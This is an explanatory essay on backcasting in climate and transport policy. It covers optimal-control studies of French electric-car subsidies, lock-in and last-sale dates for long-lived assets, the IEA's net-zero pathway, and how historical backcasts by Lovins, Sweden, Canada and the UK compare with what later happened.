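Lakshmanan, Guichet and Sciarretta (2025), in *Backcasting Policies in Transport Systems as an Optimal Control Problem*, applied this to French subsidies for electric cars between 2022 and 2050. Their problem has four parts:

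- The states are the numbers of electric cars and of petrol and diesel cars on the road, by age.
- The control, meaning the thing the planner chooses, is the subsidy for each electric car in each year.
- The cost is the total that the state pays out: each year's subsidy times that year's sales of electric cars, added up over all the years.
- The end condition is that cars emit no more than 12.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050.

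A simulation model calculates each year's car fleet from the previous year's. Some old cars leave the fleet each year, at rates that give an average life of about 11 years. The model takes the total distance people want to drive as given and calculates how many new cars are needed to cover it. Buyers choose between electric and other cars based on purchase price, running costs and how easily they can charge. The subsidy lowers the price of electric cars, which raises their share of sales.

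Planners more often write a few scenarios and simulate each. Lakshmanan and colleagues object that this leaves most possible policies unexamined. Even ten possible subsidy levels in each of 28 years give 10²⁸ schedules, which an optimisation procedure can search without trying each one.

It does so partly by working backwards from 2050 to calculate a shadow price for each kind of car, which is how much one more such car would add to the cost of meeting the target. An electric car has a lower shadow price than a petrol car, and the difference is what the state gains when a buyer switches. Raising the subsidy by a euro is worthwhile as long as the gain from extra switchers exceeds the extra cost, which includes another euro for everyone who would have bought an electric car anyway.

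Lakshmanan and colleagues took their target from a forecast, so it doesn't represent what the climate needs. In their model, a constant subsidy of €5,000 per car cost €215 billion and led to emissions of 12.3 million tonnes in 2050, and they looked for the cheapest way to reach the same emissions figure. With no subsidy, emissions in 2050 were 15.3 million tonnes, so most of the change in the model happens without help from the state.

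The cheapest schedule costs €196.2 billion, with no subsidy in the early years and a rising subsidy towards the end. Lakshmanan and colleagues describe this as a saving of around 30%, but the two costs in their table differ by only about 9%. A 9% saving could easily disappear if buyers responded to the subsidy a little differently from how they do in the model.

The main reason to wait is that cars wear out. The end condition covers only emissions in 2050, and a car bought in 2023 will probably be scrap by then, so subsidising it does almost nothing to meet the target. However, the schedule leads to more emissions over the whole period than the constant subsidy does.

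### A different limit, the opposite advice

Lakshmanan and colleagues pointed out this drawback and suggested limiting total emissions as a next step. Their companion paper, *Backcasting the Optimal Decisions in Transport Systems* (2025), uses the same model, country and period, but replaces the earlier end condition with a limit of 0.91 billion tonnes on total emissions from 2022 to 2050, which is the total under the constant subsidy.

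The cheapest schedule now starts with a subsidy of nearly half the price of an electric car, and falls until it reaches zero. It costs €95.3 billion, about 55% less than the constant subsidy. Here are all the policies from the two papers:

| Policy | CO2 in 2050, million tonnes | CO2 from 2022 to 2050, billion tonnes | Cost to the state, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 15.3 | 0.98 | 0 |
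| Constant €5,000 | 12.3 | 0.91 | 215 |
| Cheapest for the 2050 limit | 12.3 | More than 0.91 | 196.2 |
| Cheapest for the running total | Probably more than 12.3 | 0.91 | 95.3 |
| Subsidy covering the whole price | 4.3 | 0.65 | 1,497 |
| Ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2022 | 0.4 | 0.49 | No subsidy |

A simplified calculation shows why the advice reverses. Suppose that 90% of cars survive from each year to the next, and that all petrol cars emit the same amount. About 6% of the petrol cars bought in 2023 are then still running in 2050. If only emissions in 2050 count, buying an electric car instead of a petrol one therefore does about 17 times as much good in 2050 as in 2023. If every year's emissions count, the 2023 purchase does about nine and a half times as much good as the 2050 one, because it avoids an average of about nine and a half years of petrol emissions by the end of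 2050, rather than one year.

In 2022, the best subsidy for France to pay that year was zero under one calculation and almost half the price under the other. Both policies pass the test of the feasible set, because the state could follow either for a few years and still reach the 2050 figure. They differ in cost, which depends on how the target is defined. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so the running total is closer to what matters for the climate, and the case for an early subsidy is stronger.

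The table also shows how much the choice of control and cost can determine the result before the optimisation is run. A ban cuts 2050 emissions almost to zero without any subsidy, but the optimisation could not have selected it because it could vary only the subsidy. If a ban had been available, it would have looked almost free, because the cost leaves out what drivers pay.

The model also takes as given the future price of electric cars, the spread of chargers and the public's growing familiarity with the technology. In the model, a subsidy in 2023 therefore can't make cars cheaper in 2035 by helping manufacturers learn, or lead buyers' neighbours to buy one too. These effects are among the main reasons for subsidising a new technology early. If the model included them, waiting would probably look worse even under the 2050 limit.

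Adding such connections makes the calculation harder to follow. *Developing a Dynamic Mobility Model for Backcasting Applications* (Héraud, Lakshmanan and Sciarretta, 2025) extends the approach to a city that introduces shared driverless cars and chooses how many to add each year. Its model has more than a hundred feedback loops. In one, more driverless cars draw passengers away from the metro, so fewer trains run and the metro becomes even less attractive.

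Héraud and colleagues also worked out when adding electric driverless cars could increase emissions. Driverless cars can follow each other more closely, which frees up road space. If they free up more space than they occupy, traffic speeds up, and some people go back to driving their own petrol cars. Emissions won't necessarily rise as a result, but at least in a simplified version of the model, they can rise only if the driverless cars free up more space than they occupy. The researchers ran the model forwards to look for effects like these before they tried to work back from an emissions target.

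## Choices the target settles: long-lived assets and long lead times

Some decisions don't need a complex model. Suppose a country aims to have no fossil-fuel heating in 2050, and a town council has to replace its office boiler in 2026. A gas boiler that lasts 25 years would still be running in 2051, past the target date. The council can work this out without predicting gas prices or the elections of the 2030s.

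The boiler is an example of lock-in, where a long-lived asset, rule or habit makes later change slow or costly. A contract can have the same effect. If the council lets a company run the town's car parks until 2055 and promises to compensate it for every space removed, later councils will have to pay the company whenever they replace parking spaces with a tram stop.

The test gives a firm answer when the asset or rule will last until the target date and is expensive to undo. It also gives one when preparation takes up most of the time left before that date, as it will for the tram by the early 2030s.

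### The last sale date

Suppose no asset of a certain kind may be running in the target year T, and each one lasts L years. An asset sold in year s runs until s + L, so the last acceptable sale date is T − L.

For a target year of 2050, the subtraction gives:

| Asset | Assumed life, years | Last sale date |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 15 | 2035 |
| Boiler | 25 | 2025 |
| Coal power station | 40 | 2010 |

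The last row means that any coal station built since 2010 will have to close early or change how it works.

The rule treats every car as lasting exactly 15 years, but some last much longer. In the simplified French car fleet, where 90% of cars survive from each year to the next, the average life is about ten years, which suggests a last sale date of 2040. But 35% of the cars sold in 2040 would still be on the road in 2050. For less than 5% of the last cars sold to remain in 2050, sales would have had to stop in 2021. Real cars are rarely scrapped in their first few years, and most are scrapped by their twenties, so the real gap between the two dates is smaller. Still, a planner who needs almost all the cars gone should use the life of the longest-lasting cars instead of the average.

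### Scrapping early and converting

Owners can also scrap equipment that still works. Suppose a boiler costs €2,500, or €100 for each year of its life, and a country with 20 million boilers sells 800,000 a year. If the country allows sales until 2035 instead of stopping them in 2025, owners will have to scrap boilers bought in 2026 one year early, those bought in 2027 two years early, and so on, up to ten years early for those bought in 2035. The lost years are worth about €4.4 billion, or €550 per boiler, which is a lot of money but an amount a rich country could pay.

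Assets sold after the last sale date cost extra because they have to be scrapped early to meet the target. How firm the date is depends on the asset. Scrapping a boiler ten years early wastes €1,000. Closing a €2 billion power station halfway through its life wastes about €1 billion, and its owner may challenge the closure in court.

There are two reasons not to rely much on early scrapping, even for boilers. First, installers in the earlier boiler example could replace at most a million a year, so a country that kept fitting gas boilers until 2035 could replace at most 15 million of its remaining 20 million by 2050. Second, a government that doesn't dare stop people buying new boilers in 2026 will probably find it no easier to remove working ones from their homes in 2049.

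The rule is weaker still when an asset can be converted. A boiler that can be changed to burn hydrogen, or a power station that can be fitted with carbon capture equipment, can outlast the target date without causing the target to be missed. But a "hydrogen-ready" boiler only helps if somebody later supplies the hydrogen. Making the boiler hydrogen-ready costs little today, and nearly all of the expense and risk falls on whoever has to convert the gas network. A planner should therefore ask who will pay for the conversion and whether anyone has done it at scale.

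### What existing equipment will emit

The last sale date works for a target set for a single year. A limit on total emissions counts every year of operation, so researchers estimate committed emissions. They multiply what each existing power station, factory or vehicle emits in a year by the number of years it probably has left, then add up the results.

In its 2022 report, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, estimated that existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 to the end of its life, based on how long such equipment has lasted and how heavily people have used it. Pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot allow about 510 billion tonnes from all sources. The power stations then planned would raise the 660 billion tonnes to about 850 billion, close to the 890 billion in pathways that limit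 warming to 2°C.

The carbon budget for 1.5°C has shrunk a great deal since. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that 130 billion tonnes remain for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, and at that rate the budget will run out in 2029. For an 83% chance, only 30 billion tonnes remain, less than a year's emissions.

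The IPCC's estimate of committed emissions is also out of date, since some of the equipment it covers has closed and people have built more. But even if that equipment had produced all the world's emissions from 2018 to 2025, at 42 billion tonnes a year, it would still have about 320 billion tonnes left to emit, roughly two and a half times the remaining limit.

The word "committed" is a little too strong, because the figure assumes that owners will keep behaving as they have in the past. They could close plants early, run them for fewer hours or convert them. The comparison shows that stopping new construction would no longer be enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, and that governments would also have to deal with what has already been built.

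Much of that equipment is young. Levi (2021), in slides for the International Energy Agency (IEA), put the average age of the world's main ironmaking furnaces at 13 to 14 years, with about 60% of the stock in China. If these furnaces run for forty years, one of average age will close in about 2047. Operators also refurbish old furnaces, which can add years to their lives, so refurbishing one deserves the same scrutiny as building one.

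Estimates of the remaining limit can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's choices. Climate Change Tracker's figure didn't fall over the past year, despite the 42 billion tonnes emitted, because scientists found that human-caused warming had increased by less than they expected. A planner shouldn't let the decision on one furnace depend on the last few billion tonnes of the estimate.

### A backcast for the world's energy

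The best-known attempt to turn a climate target into dates is the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* (2021). Its target was a world energy system with no net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. The pathway has more than 400 milestones. In an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) writes that the scenario "works backwards from this target" and starts from today's energy system.

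Two of its milestones fit the lifetime rule almost exactly. Sales of new petrol and diesel cars end by 2035, 15 years before the target date, and restrictions on new fossil-fuel boilers begin in 2025, 25 years before it.

The BBC's *Climate change* simplified the boiler milestone in its headline, "Ban new gas boilers from 2025 to reach net-zero". In the extracts from the main report in Kyoto Club's *Net Zero by 2050*, only coal and oil boilers disappear from sale in 2025. Gas boilers stay on sale if they can burn pure hydrogen, and their sales fall by more than 40% by 2030 and 90% by 2050. The IEA could allow these sales only because it assumed that conversion to hydrogen would work.

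Each milestone also depends on other things happening at the right time. The third column of this table shows what the IEA changed in its 2023 update:

| Milestone in 2021 | What has to happen alongside it | In the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| No new coal or oil boilers from 2025; new gas boilers can burn hydrogen | Heat pump installations rise from 1.5 million a month to about 5 million by 2030 | Heat pumps meet 25% of demand for space heating in 2030 and 55% in 2050 |
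| No new petrol or diesel cars by 2035 | Public chargers rise from 1 million to 40 million by 2030, and yearly battery output about fortyfold | Electric cars exceed 65% of sales in 2030, up from 60% |
| No new oil and gas fields beyond those committed by 2021 | Demand falls by 2050, by 75% for oil and 55% for gas | No new conventional projects with long lead times |
| No new approvals for coal power stations without carbon capture | Renewables supply almost 90% of electricity in 2050 | Stations under construction at the start of 2023 may go ahead |

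The car milestone shows that a last sale date also sets earlier deadlines. Petrol car sales can't end in 2035 unless buyers have an alternative, so battery factories have to be built first. The IEA's pathway needs almost twenty very large ones to open each year for ten years.

Lead times matter even more for technologies that aren't yet on sale. In the 2021 pathway, almost half of the emission cuts in 2050 come from technologies that were then still prototypes or demonstrations. The pathway has operators fitting ten heavy industrial plants with carbon capture every month from 2030, or about 2,400 by 2050, so engineers have to finish demonstrating the equipment in the 2020s. The IEA wanted about $90 billion of public money for demonstration projects before 2030, but found only about $25 billion in budgets. The target gives a ministry a firm reason to start such projects early, but no way to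 know which of them will work.

The IEA called its route "a path, not necessarily the path". One of its very demanding assumptions was that the world economy would grow by 40% by 2030 while using 7% less energy, which requires efficiency to improve about three times as fast as over the previous two decades. If efficiency improved more slowly, the world would need more clean energy, or more of the fossil fuel that other milestones remove.

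### How the pathway moved

The IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) kept heat pumps as the main replacement for boilers. It relied less on hydrogen and carbon capture than the 2021 version, because both had developed more slowly than the IEA expected and electrification looked more promising. That comment was about heavy industry and long-distance transport, but it gives little encouragement to anyone who bought a gas boiler expecting to run it on hydrogen later. Innovation had progressed overall, however, and the share of 2050 emissions cuts that depended on unfinished technologies had dropped from almost half to around 35%.

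The climate outcome changed more. The IEA revises the scenario every year, and its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that delay has made each version warmer than the last. In the 2024 edition, warming peaked just below 1.6°C around 2040 and fell back below 1.5°C by 2100. The IEA raised the scenario's near-term emissions again in 2025. Evans reports that by the 2026 edition, the peak was 1.7°C and warming stayed above 1.5°C for decades.

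The IEA kept 2050 as the date for net zero throughout, even as cumulative emissions grew. The pathway now lets them exceed the limit and relies on removing the excess afterwards.

This is reasonable for an agency that has to start each edition from current conditions. But readers can't conclude from a new edition that the original target is still achievable. Modellers can nearly always construct another path from the present to 1.5°C in 2100 if they allow a larger overshoot and assume that people will later remove enough carbon dioxide from the air.

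The boiler date has now passed, but companies still sell oil boilers. By the lifetime rule, one sold in 2026 will have to be scrapped a year early, at a small cost. A missed milestone of this kind doesn't put the 2050 date out of reach, but every further year of sales raises the cost of meeting it. The oil these boilers burn before 2050 also adds to the running total of emissions, and scrapping them won't reverse that.

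### Does the target rule out new oil fields?

The oil and gas milestone has caused the most argument, partly because the IEA stated it in different ways. In its 2021 summary, the agency wrote that no new fields were needed "in our net zero pathway". Its press release, *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net zero emissions by 2050*, listed "from today, no investment in new fossil fuel supply projects". By 2023 the wording covered only new projects with long lead times, which S&P Global (2023) described as a marginal softening.

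In September 2025 the IEA published a study of how quickly production from existing fields declines. Evans (2025), in *IEA reiterates ‘no new oil and gas needed’*, reports that companies were spending around $500 billion a year just to keep output level. The National Center for Energy Analytics, in *The International Energy Agency Acknowledges the Need for More Oil and Gas*, called the study a significant departure from the IEA's 2021 position. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, complained that the IEA was contradicting itself and that its net-zero scenario had discouraged investment, according to Argus Media.

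The two findings are compatible. In the 2021 pathway, oil demand falls from about 90 million barrels a day to 24 million in thirty years, or roughly 4.3% a year. If output from existing fields, with continued spending on them, falls at the same rate, supply matches demand and nobody needs a new field. But if demand falls by only 1% a year, it will be about 81 million barrels a day after ten years, and the existing fields will supply 58 million. New fields would then have to fill most of the gap, or prices would rise until people used less.

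"No new fields" therefore depends on demand falling quickly. In that case there is even some oil to spare. Evans reports that in the IEA's scenario, companies close some expensive projects early, removing about 8 million barrels a day from the market in 2050.

The IISD, a sustainable development institute, argues that the conclusion follows from "the arithmetic of 1.5°C" and doesn't depend on the IEA's modelling choices. This is mostly right, but modellers still have to make some assumptions. A limit on total carbon dioxide doesn't determine how much of it may come from oil and how much from coal, or how much people will later remove from the air. The IEA assumed little removal. With a lot more, the same temperature target would leave room for more oil.

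The lifetime rule can't close these gaps, because it works only where the target requires zero. Sales of petrol cars must end by 2035 if none are to be on the road by 2050, but the IEA's scenario for 2050 still uses some oil, for example in plastics. The case against a new oil field therefore depends on comparing quantities of oil, which vary with the pathway.

Lead times strengthen the case. Evans puts the average time from exploration licence to first oil at nearly 20 years: five to find the field, eight to assess and approve it, and six to build. A field licensed in 2026 would start producing in about 2045, when demand in the 2021 pathway is down to a third of its starting level, and might then run for another 15 or 20 years. It is hard to think of a pathway to 1.5°C that needs that oil, unless it relies on very large carbon removals.

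This also makes the 2023 wording look less like a retreat, because the narrower milestone restricts the projects with the worst lock-in. Shale wells start producing soon after drilling and their output falls quickly, so a shale well approved today commits the world to much less oil in the 2040s than a conventional field does.

New fields can't immediately relieve a present shortage either, and approving them may make the later stages of the transition harder, according to the IEA in Argus Media's *New oil and gas 'challenging' energy transition* (2023). Once a company has paid for a platform, pumping costs little, so the company has a strong incentive to continue and to lobby against policies that would stop it.

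But a minister may expect the world to miss the target. According to Evans's 2026 article, the world is on course for at least 2.4°C, and at that pace of change there would probably be buyers for the output of some new fields. The backcast can show her that the field doesn't fit the target, but not whether other countries will pursue that target.

### How development banks judge a project

Multilateral development banks, which several governments own jointly, apply this kind of test to their loans. In 2017 they promised to support the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which countries aimed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In June 2023 they published common principles for judging new projects, according to Germanwatch's *Multilateral Development Banks’ Paris Alignment Methodologies*. The World Bank's *Joint MDB Paris Alignment Approach* describes the result as "aligned"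 or "not aligned", on both cutting emissions and adapting to climate change.

On emissions, a bank first checks two lists. One contains activities the banks consider aligned with the agreement almost anywhere, such as wind and solar power. The other is a short list of activities they consider incompatible with it in any country: mining coal or peat for power stations, and generating electricity from either fuel.

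Most of the difficult cases are on neither list. For a direct loan to a project, the bank then asks five questions:

1. Is the project inconsistent with the country's current climate pledge under the agreement?
2. Is it inconsistent with the country's long-term low-emission strategy?
3. Is it inconsistent with global pathways for its sector, allowing for differences between rich and poor countries?
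4. Does it prevent a later move to aligned activities, or depend on activities that aren't aligned?
5. Would the risk of having to close early make it uneconomic?

The fourth question is about lock-in, and the fifth is about the cost of retiring an asset early. A gas power station that opened in 2029 and ran for thirty years would still be burning gas in 2058, so a bank that applied the lifetime rule to a 2050 target would refuse the loan. Under the joint principles, the bank could approve it if the country's plans include gas and the owner can show that the station could later close or convert at a bearable cost. Its decision would then depend on what it expects of hydrogen or carbon capture in the 2040s.

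The version of the principles published by the Council of Europe Development Bank allows banks to apply them differently, and each bank uses its own guidance. The World Bank considers its methods consistent with the joint approach and says the banks will keep working to make their practices more alike.

Outsiders often can't check how a bank reached its verdict. Germanwatch, a German environmental group, found that some banks publish nothing, some publish a single sentence, and the Inter-American Development Bank publishes a full assessment for some projects. It used two case studies to argue that the weaknesses are systemic, and asked whether the joint principles are strong enough to ensure alignment. Two cases can't show how often banks get it wrong, and outsiders can't find out when banks publish only one sentence of reasoning.

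In *Ambitious alignment with the Paris Agreement in public development banks* (2024), the French climate research institute I4CE recommends that banks presume a project is not aligned whenever they can't clearly classify it, and that they use the list of always-aligned activities sparingly. A project that nobody knows much about would fail under this approach, but it may well pass under the joint principles, because banks use the five questions to look for evidence against a project.

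The stricter presumption can do harm, since a town that doesn't get its gas-fired power station may keep running its hospital on diesel generators. The presumption makes most sense for projects that will last past the target date and would be expensive to close or convert. The bank could ask the power station's owner to show who will pay for conversion, and by when. It has much less reason to require this for a generator that will wear out in eight years.

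## The record in energy and national climate planning

Development banks apply the test to one loan at a time, but other planners have backcast whole national energy systems. The oldest of these backcasts have now reached their target years, so we can compare them with what happened.

### Judging success

The obvious way to judge a backcast is by whether the country reached its target. Even if the country missed it, officials may have made better decisions because of the backcast, or taken seriously an option they would otherwise have ignored.

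A country can also reach a target for reasons unrelated to the plan. Suppose that in 2050 only a quarter of trips into the town centre are by car. People may have switched to the tram, or petrol may have become so expensive that they gave up driving, while the tram runs half empty. The traffic count would be the same in both cases. To credit the backcast, the council would have to know what would have happened without it. It can't be certain of that, but it can check whether anyone changed a decision after reading the plan, and whether the result came about through the plan's steps.

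Some projections come true by luck. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews long-term forecasts of American energy use. One of them, a 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, was about right for 1980 because two errors cancelled out. Its researchers expected too little growth in the 1960s and did not foresee the oil embargos of the 1970s. Their middle projection for 2000 was more than a third too high.

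A forecast can also turn out wrong because people listened to it and avoided the problem. Craig and colleagues therefore judge long-term forecasts mainly by their effect on people at the time. They would count a forecast as successful if it helps energy planners or changes how the public and officials see the issue. This standard is generous, since a popular forecast that misled everyone would meet it.

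### Two paths for American energy

The soft energy path, which began the method, is a good case for these questions because its author gave dates and quantities. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, set out two ways the United States could develop over the next fifty years. The "hard path" extended the policy of the day, with 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 very large coal power stations by 2000. The "soft path" cut waste and used coal in cleaner, smaller plants during the transition to renewable energy. He wrote that the sketch of this path "works backward from a strategic goal", a country living almost entirely on renewable energy by 2025.

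Lovins began by asking what people use energy for. About 58% of the energy that reached American users provided heat, and 38% provided motion, mostly in vehicles. Only about 8% went to uses that required electricity, such as lighting, electronics and some motors. Yet electricity supplied 13%, and generating it took 29% of the country's fossil fuel, because a power station turns about two thirds of its fuel into waste heat. Lovins said using electricity to warm a room was "like cutting butter with a chainsaw". Insulation could reduce the need for heat, and a rooftop solar collector could supply much of the rest.

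From this he estimated that Americans could double the efficiency of their energy use by about 2000 with little change in how they lived. The country then used about 75 quads a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, the usual American measure of national energy use). On the soft path it would use about 95 in 2000, and less after that. This table compares his figure with projections that he and Craig and colleagues report:

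| Projection for 2000 | Quads |
|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, middle projection | 134 |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 191 |
| Most official projections in 1976 | 130 to 170 |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, 1976, with modest conservation | 101 to 126 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 159 |
| Lovins's soft path, 1976 | 95 |
| Actual use in 2000 | 98 |

### What he got right about demand

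Lovins came closer to actual energy use than almost anyone else. The official forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep rising in step with the economy. Better price forecasts would not have been enough to correct their error, since Hudson and Jorgenson got the oil and electricity prices of 2000 about right and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Craig and colleagues cite later work in which models of this type matched actual energy use only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The modellers had underestimated people's ability to find better ways of using energy.

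The match is weaker when the years around 2000 are included. On the soft path, energy use was falling by the end of the century, but actual use rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. It reached a record 99 quads in 2007 and was 96 in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). Americans have used about the same amount of energy for twenty-five years while their economy has grown a great deal. This is much closer to the soft path than to the hard one, but it isn't the decline he sketched.

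It is difficult to credit the backcast with this result. *Farewell to Fossil Fuels* (Lovins, 2012) reports that the energy needed for each dollar of output had halved by 2010, "driven by no central plan or visionary intent". Lovins attributes this to people wanting profit, security and health. Oil prices had risen sharply after 1973 and again after 1979. One of the most effective policies, fuel-efficiency standards for cars, became law in 1975, the year before his article appeared. Lovins correctly foresaw what people could do once energy was expensive, but they would have done much of it without his article.

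### What he got wrong about supply and timing

Lovins drew the contribution of each energy source as a band on a graph and warned that the proportions were only illustrative. Readers have taken slightly different numbers from it. For the renewable share in 2000, Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, gives 30%, and Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* gives 33%. The difference hardly matters, because the actual share was so much smaller. The 2025 figures here come from EIA's *U.S. energy facts explained*:

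| Source | On the soft path | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | About 30% of energy in 2000, virtually all in 2025 | About 3% in 2000, without large dams; 9% in 2025, with them |
| Oil and gas | A shrinking share, with little left by 2025 | 74% in 2025 |
| Coal | Mining less than doubles, then declines | Mining rose to 2.16 times its 1975 level; coal supplied 9% in 2025 |
| Nuclear | A phase-out | 9% in 2025 |

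In *A trip down the soft energy path*, Lovins conceded forty years later that renewables had taken off "roughly 35 years late". He blames the federal government, whose policies he says were largely hostile to renewables for 32 of those 40 years. He thinks his main error was about natural gas. In 1976 geologists believed gas was scarce and came mostly with oil, so he chose coal as the bridge fuel. The government shared that belief and barred power stations from burning gas from 1978 to 1987, so utilities built coal plants instead. Gas later turned out to be abundant, and in 2025 it supplied 36% of the country's energy.

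Lovins has a fair defence on timing. The growth he sketched for renewables assumed "aggressive support", which they didn't get. Lovins and Lovins (1982), in *Energy, Economics and Climate*, make the same point about their later scenarios, which show what could happen if people used energy in the way that saved them money. When a claim that something will grow depends on government support that isn't given, the outcome can neither refute nor confirm it, so readers have to judge it by checking the steps.

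One step looks doubtful on physical grounds. Lovins thought that if vehicles became three times as efficient, fuel made from farm, forest and city waste could run all American transport. Smil calculates that even with vehicles three times as efficient as in 2000, making enough ethanol from corn would take about three quarters of the country's farmland. Lovins had waste in mind rather than corn, but Smil replies that farmers have to leave much of the straw and stalks on the fields to protect the soil, which federal support could not have changed.

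The renewables that grew weren't quite the ones in the plan either. Lovins relied on solar heat, biofuels and wind, and classed solar panels that make electricity as "exotic" and unnecessary, so anyone who followed his list closely would have left them out. Those panels now cost 99.9% less than in 1976, according to *The Road Not Yet Taken*, from RMI, the institute he co-founded. They and wind turbines account for most of the recent growth in renewables.

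His opponents did no better on supply. Smil notes that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had only 81.5 that year. Both sides were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Perhaps demand was easier to get right because it depended on millions of small purchases, many of which paid for themselves. New energy sources needed factories, power lines and years of favourable policy before they could contribute much.

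### Influence without agreement

Lovins's soft path did best at getting people to consider an option they had ignored. In a survey that Craig and colleagues reproduce, nearly 200 energy experts graded the main energy studies of the 1970s from A to E. The researchers divided the experts into traditionalists, who favoured growth and nuclear power, and reformists, who worried more about the environment. The traditionalists gave Lovins an E for analytical quality but an A for influence. The reformists gave him an A− for both.

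There is some evidence that the article also influenced decisions. Lovins says President Carter invited him to the White House a year after it appeared and has since called it very helpful in forming his energy policy. A 1978 law passed under Carter let independent producers sell electricity in competition with utilities, which helped small renewable plants for a few years. Lovins is describing his own influence, so his account deserves some caution, but the survey is consistent with it.

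### Sweden keeps both futures

In the late 1970s, while Swedes were arguing about whether to rely on nuclear power or renewable energy, Måns Lönnroth, Thomas Johansson and Peter Steen described two versions of Sweden in 2015 for a government office for futures studies. One ran mainly on nuclear power and the other on renewables, much of it energy from plantations of fast-growing trees. The three men thought either was technically possible and advised the government to keep both options open.

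Swedish politicians did something close to this, though probably not by design. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided that Sweden would complete its programme of twelve reactors and close them all by 2010. All twelve were running by 1985. In 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and six of the twelve were still running in 2025. By 2015, the target year of both studies, many towns had switched their district heating from oil to wood and waste, and Sweden relied heavily on reactors and biomass.

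The researchers could reasonably say that events supported their advice. But it is hard to tell whether anyone took it, because a government that follows a careful plan to keep its options open can look very much like one that can't decide.

### Canada and the 20% target

In 1988 a conference in Toronto called on the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% by 2005, with rich countries in the lead and half of the cut coming from using less energy. In *Decarbonating Energy Systems*, Robinson (1990) examined what this meant for Canada by comparing five scenarios for 2005. Four were official projections, and none came close to the target. A government task force expected emissions to rise by 49%. Only the fifth scenario, a Canadian soft path, met the target, although it assumed about the same economic growth as the others.

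He then turned the target into a yearly rate. If the economy grew by 3% a year, Canada would have to cut the energy used per dollar of output by 46% between 1988 and 2005, or about 3.6% a year. It had managed 2.3% a year since 1973, a period with two oil shocks to encourage it. His figures also show how much depends on growth:

| Growth of the economy per year | Cut in energy per dollar by 2005 | Cut per year |
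|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 46% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 54% | 4.4% |

At 2% economic growth, Canada would have had to do only slightly better than before to meet the target, but at 4% it would have had to improve almost twice as fast. Whether the target was achievable therefore depended on a forecast of economic growth.

Robinson recommended putting energy efficiency first. He thought most of it was worth doing at expected energy prices, whatever scientists later found about the climate. He was less hopeful about changes in what a country produces, because a steelworks that closes in Canada may reopen abroad, possibly with higher emissions.

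Canada adopted several national targets over the following years but never the programme that would have met this one. By 2005 its greenhouse gas emissions were about a quarter above their 1990 level. In 2011 it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, under which it had promised a 6% cut. The outcome was far from the soft path, but it was also far below the official projection. Robinson's calculation was still useful because it showed in 1990, fifteen years ahead, that existing policy would not get Canada to its target.

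### The UK's carbon budgets

British governments have tied themselves to a target more firmly than Canada's did. In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, described several energy systems for 2050 that would each emit 60% less carbon dioxide, and the government adopted that figure. Mander and colleagues point out that the target excluded international flights and shipping, because countries had not agreed how to divide up those emissions. The target was therefore weaker than it looked. Parliament raised it to 80% in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and to net zero in 2019.

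The Act also supplied the intermediate steps that Mander and colleagues had found missing from earlier British backcasts. It requires governments to set a carbon budget, a legal limit on total emissions, for each five-year period more than a decade in advance. The Climate Change Committee, an independent adviser, recommends the level and reports to Parliament on progress every year. In effect, the country repeats its backcast every five years, each time starting from its current position.

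Heating shows how the 2050 target becomes a task for this year. For the UK's seventh carbon budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, the Climate Change Committee advised a limit of 535 million tonnes, or 107 million a year. The country emitted 407 million in 2025, so it would have to cut about 20 million tonnes every year to reach that level. It can't do this if most homes still burn gas. The milestone in the committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) is for low-carbon heating to become the normal choice by 2035, when a new boiler would have only 15 years left before the target date. The government aims for 450,000 heat pumps a year by 2030, about 250,000 of them in existing homes. In 2025 installers fitted 52,000 in existing homes, 7% more than the year before, and that number has to grow by about 37% a year to meet the 2030 aim.

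The committee's latest assessment of the budgets is as follows:

| Budget | Years | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First to third | 2008 to 2022 | Met |
| Fourth | 2023 to 2027 | Very likely to be met |
| Fifth | 2028 to 2032 | Credible policies in place |
| Sixth | 2033 to 2037 | About three fifths of the cuts have plans with few or no serious risks |
| Seventh | 2038 to 2042 | Government has proposed the level the committee advised |

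Carbon Brief reported that Parliament was due to vote on the seventh budget on the day the assessment came out.

### Why Britain met its budgets

UK emissions are now half what they were in 1990. Almost half of the fall since 2008 came from power stations, as companies closed coal plants and built wind and solar farms. Emissions from coal power reached zero in 2025. Policy contributed to this, since the government guarantees prices for new renewable plants through auctions, and the latest auction contracted a record amount.

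Emissions also fell for reasons unrelated to the budgets. People burned less fuel during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, in the first budget period, and during the pandemic, in the third. The Climate Change Committee thinks high energy prices may still be reducing the use of heating. Most of the fall in industrial emissions in 2025 came from the closure of the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks. The owner is building an electric furnace there with £500 million from the government. Until it opens, some of the steel Britain uses will probably come from furnaces in other countries, and Robinson warned about reductions of this kind.

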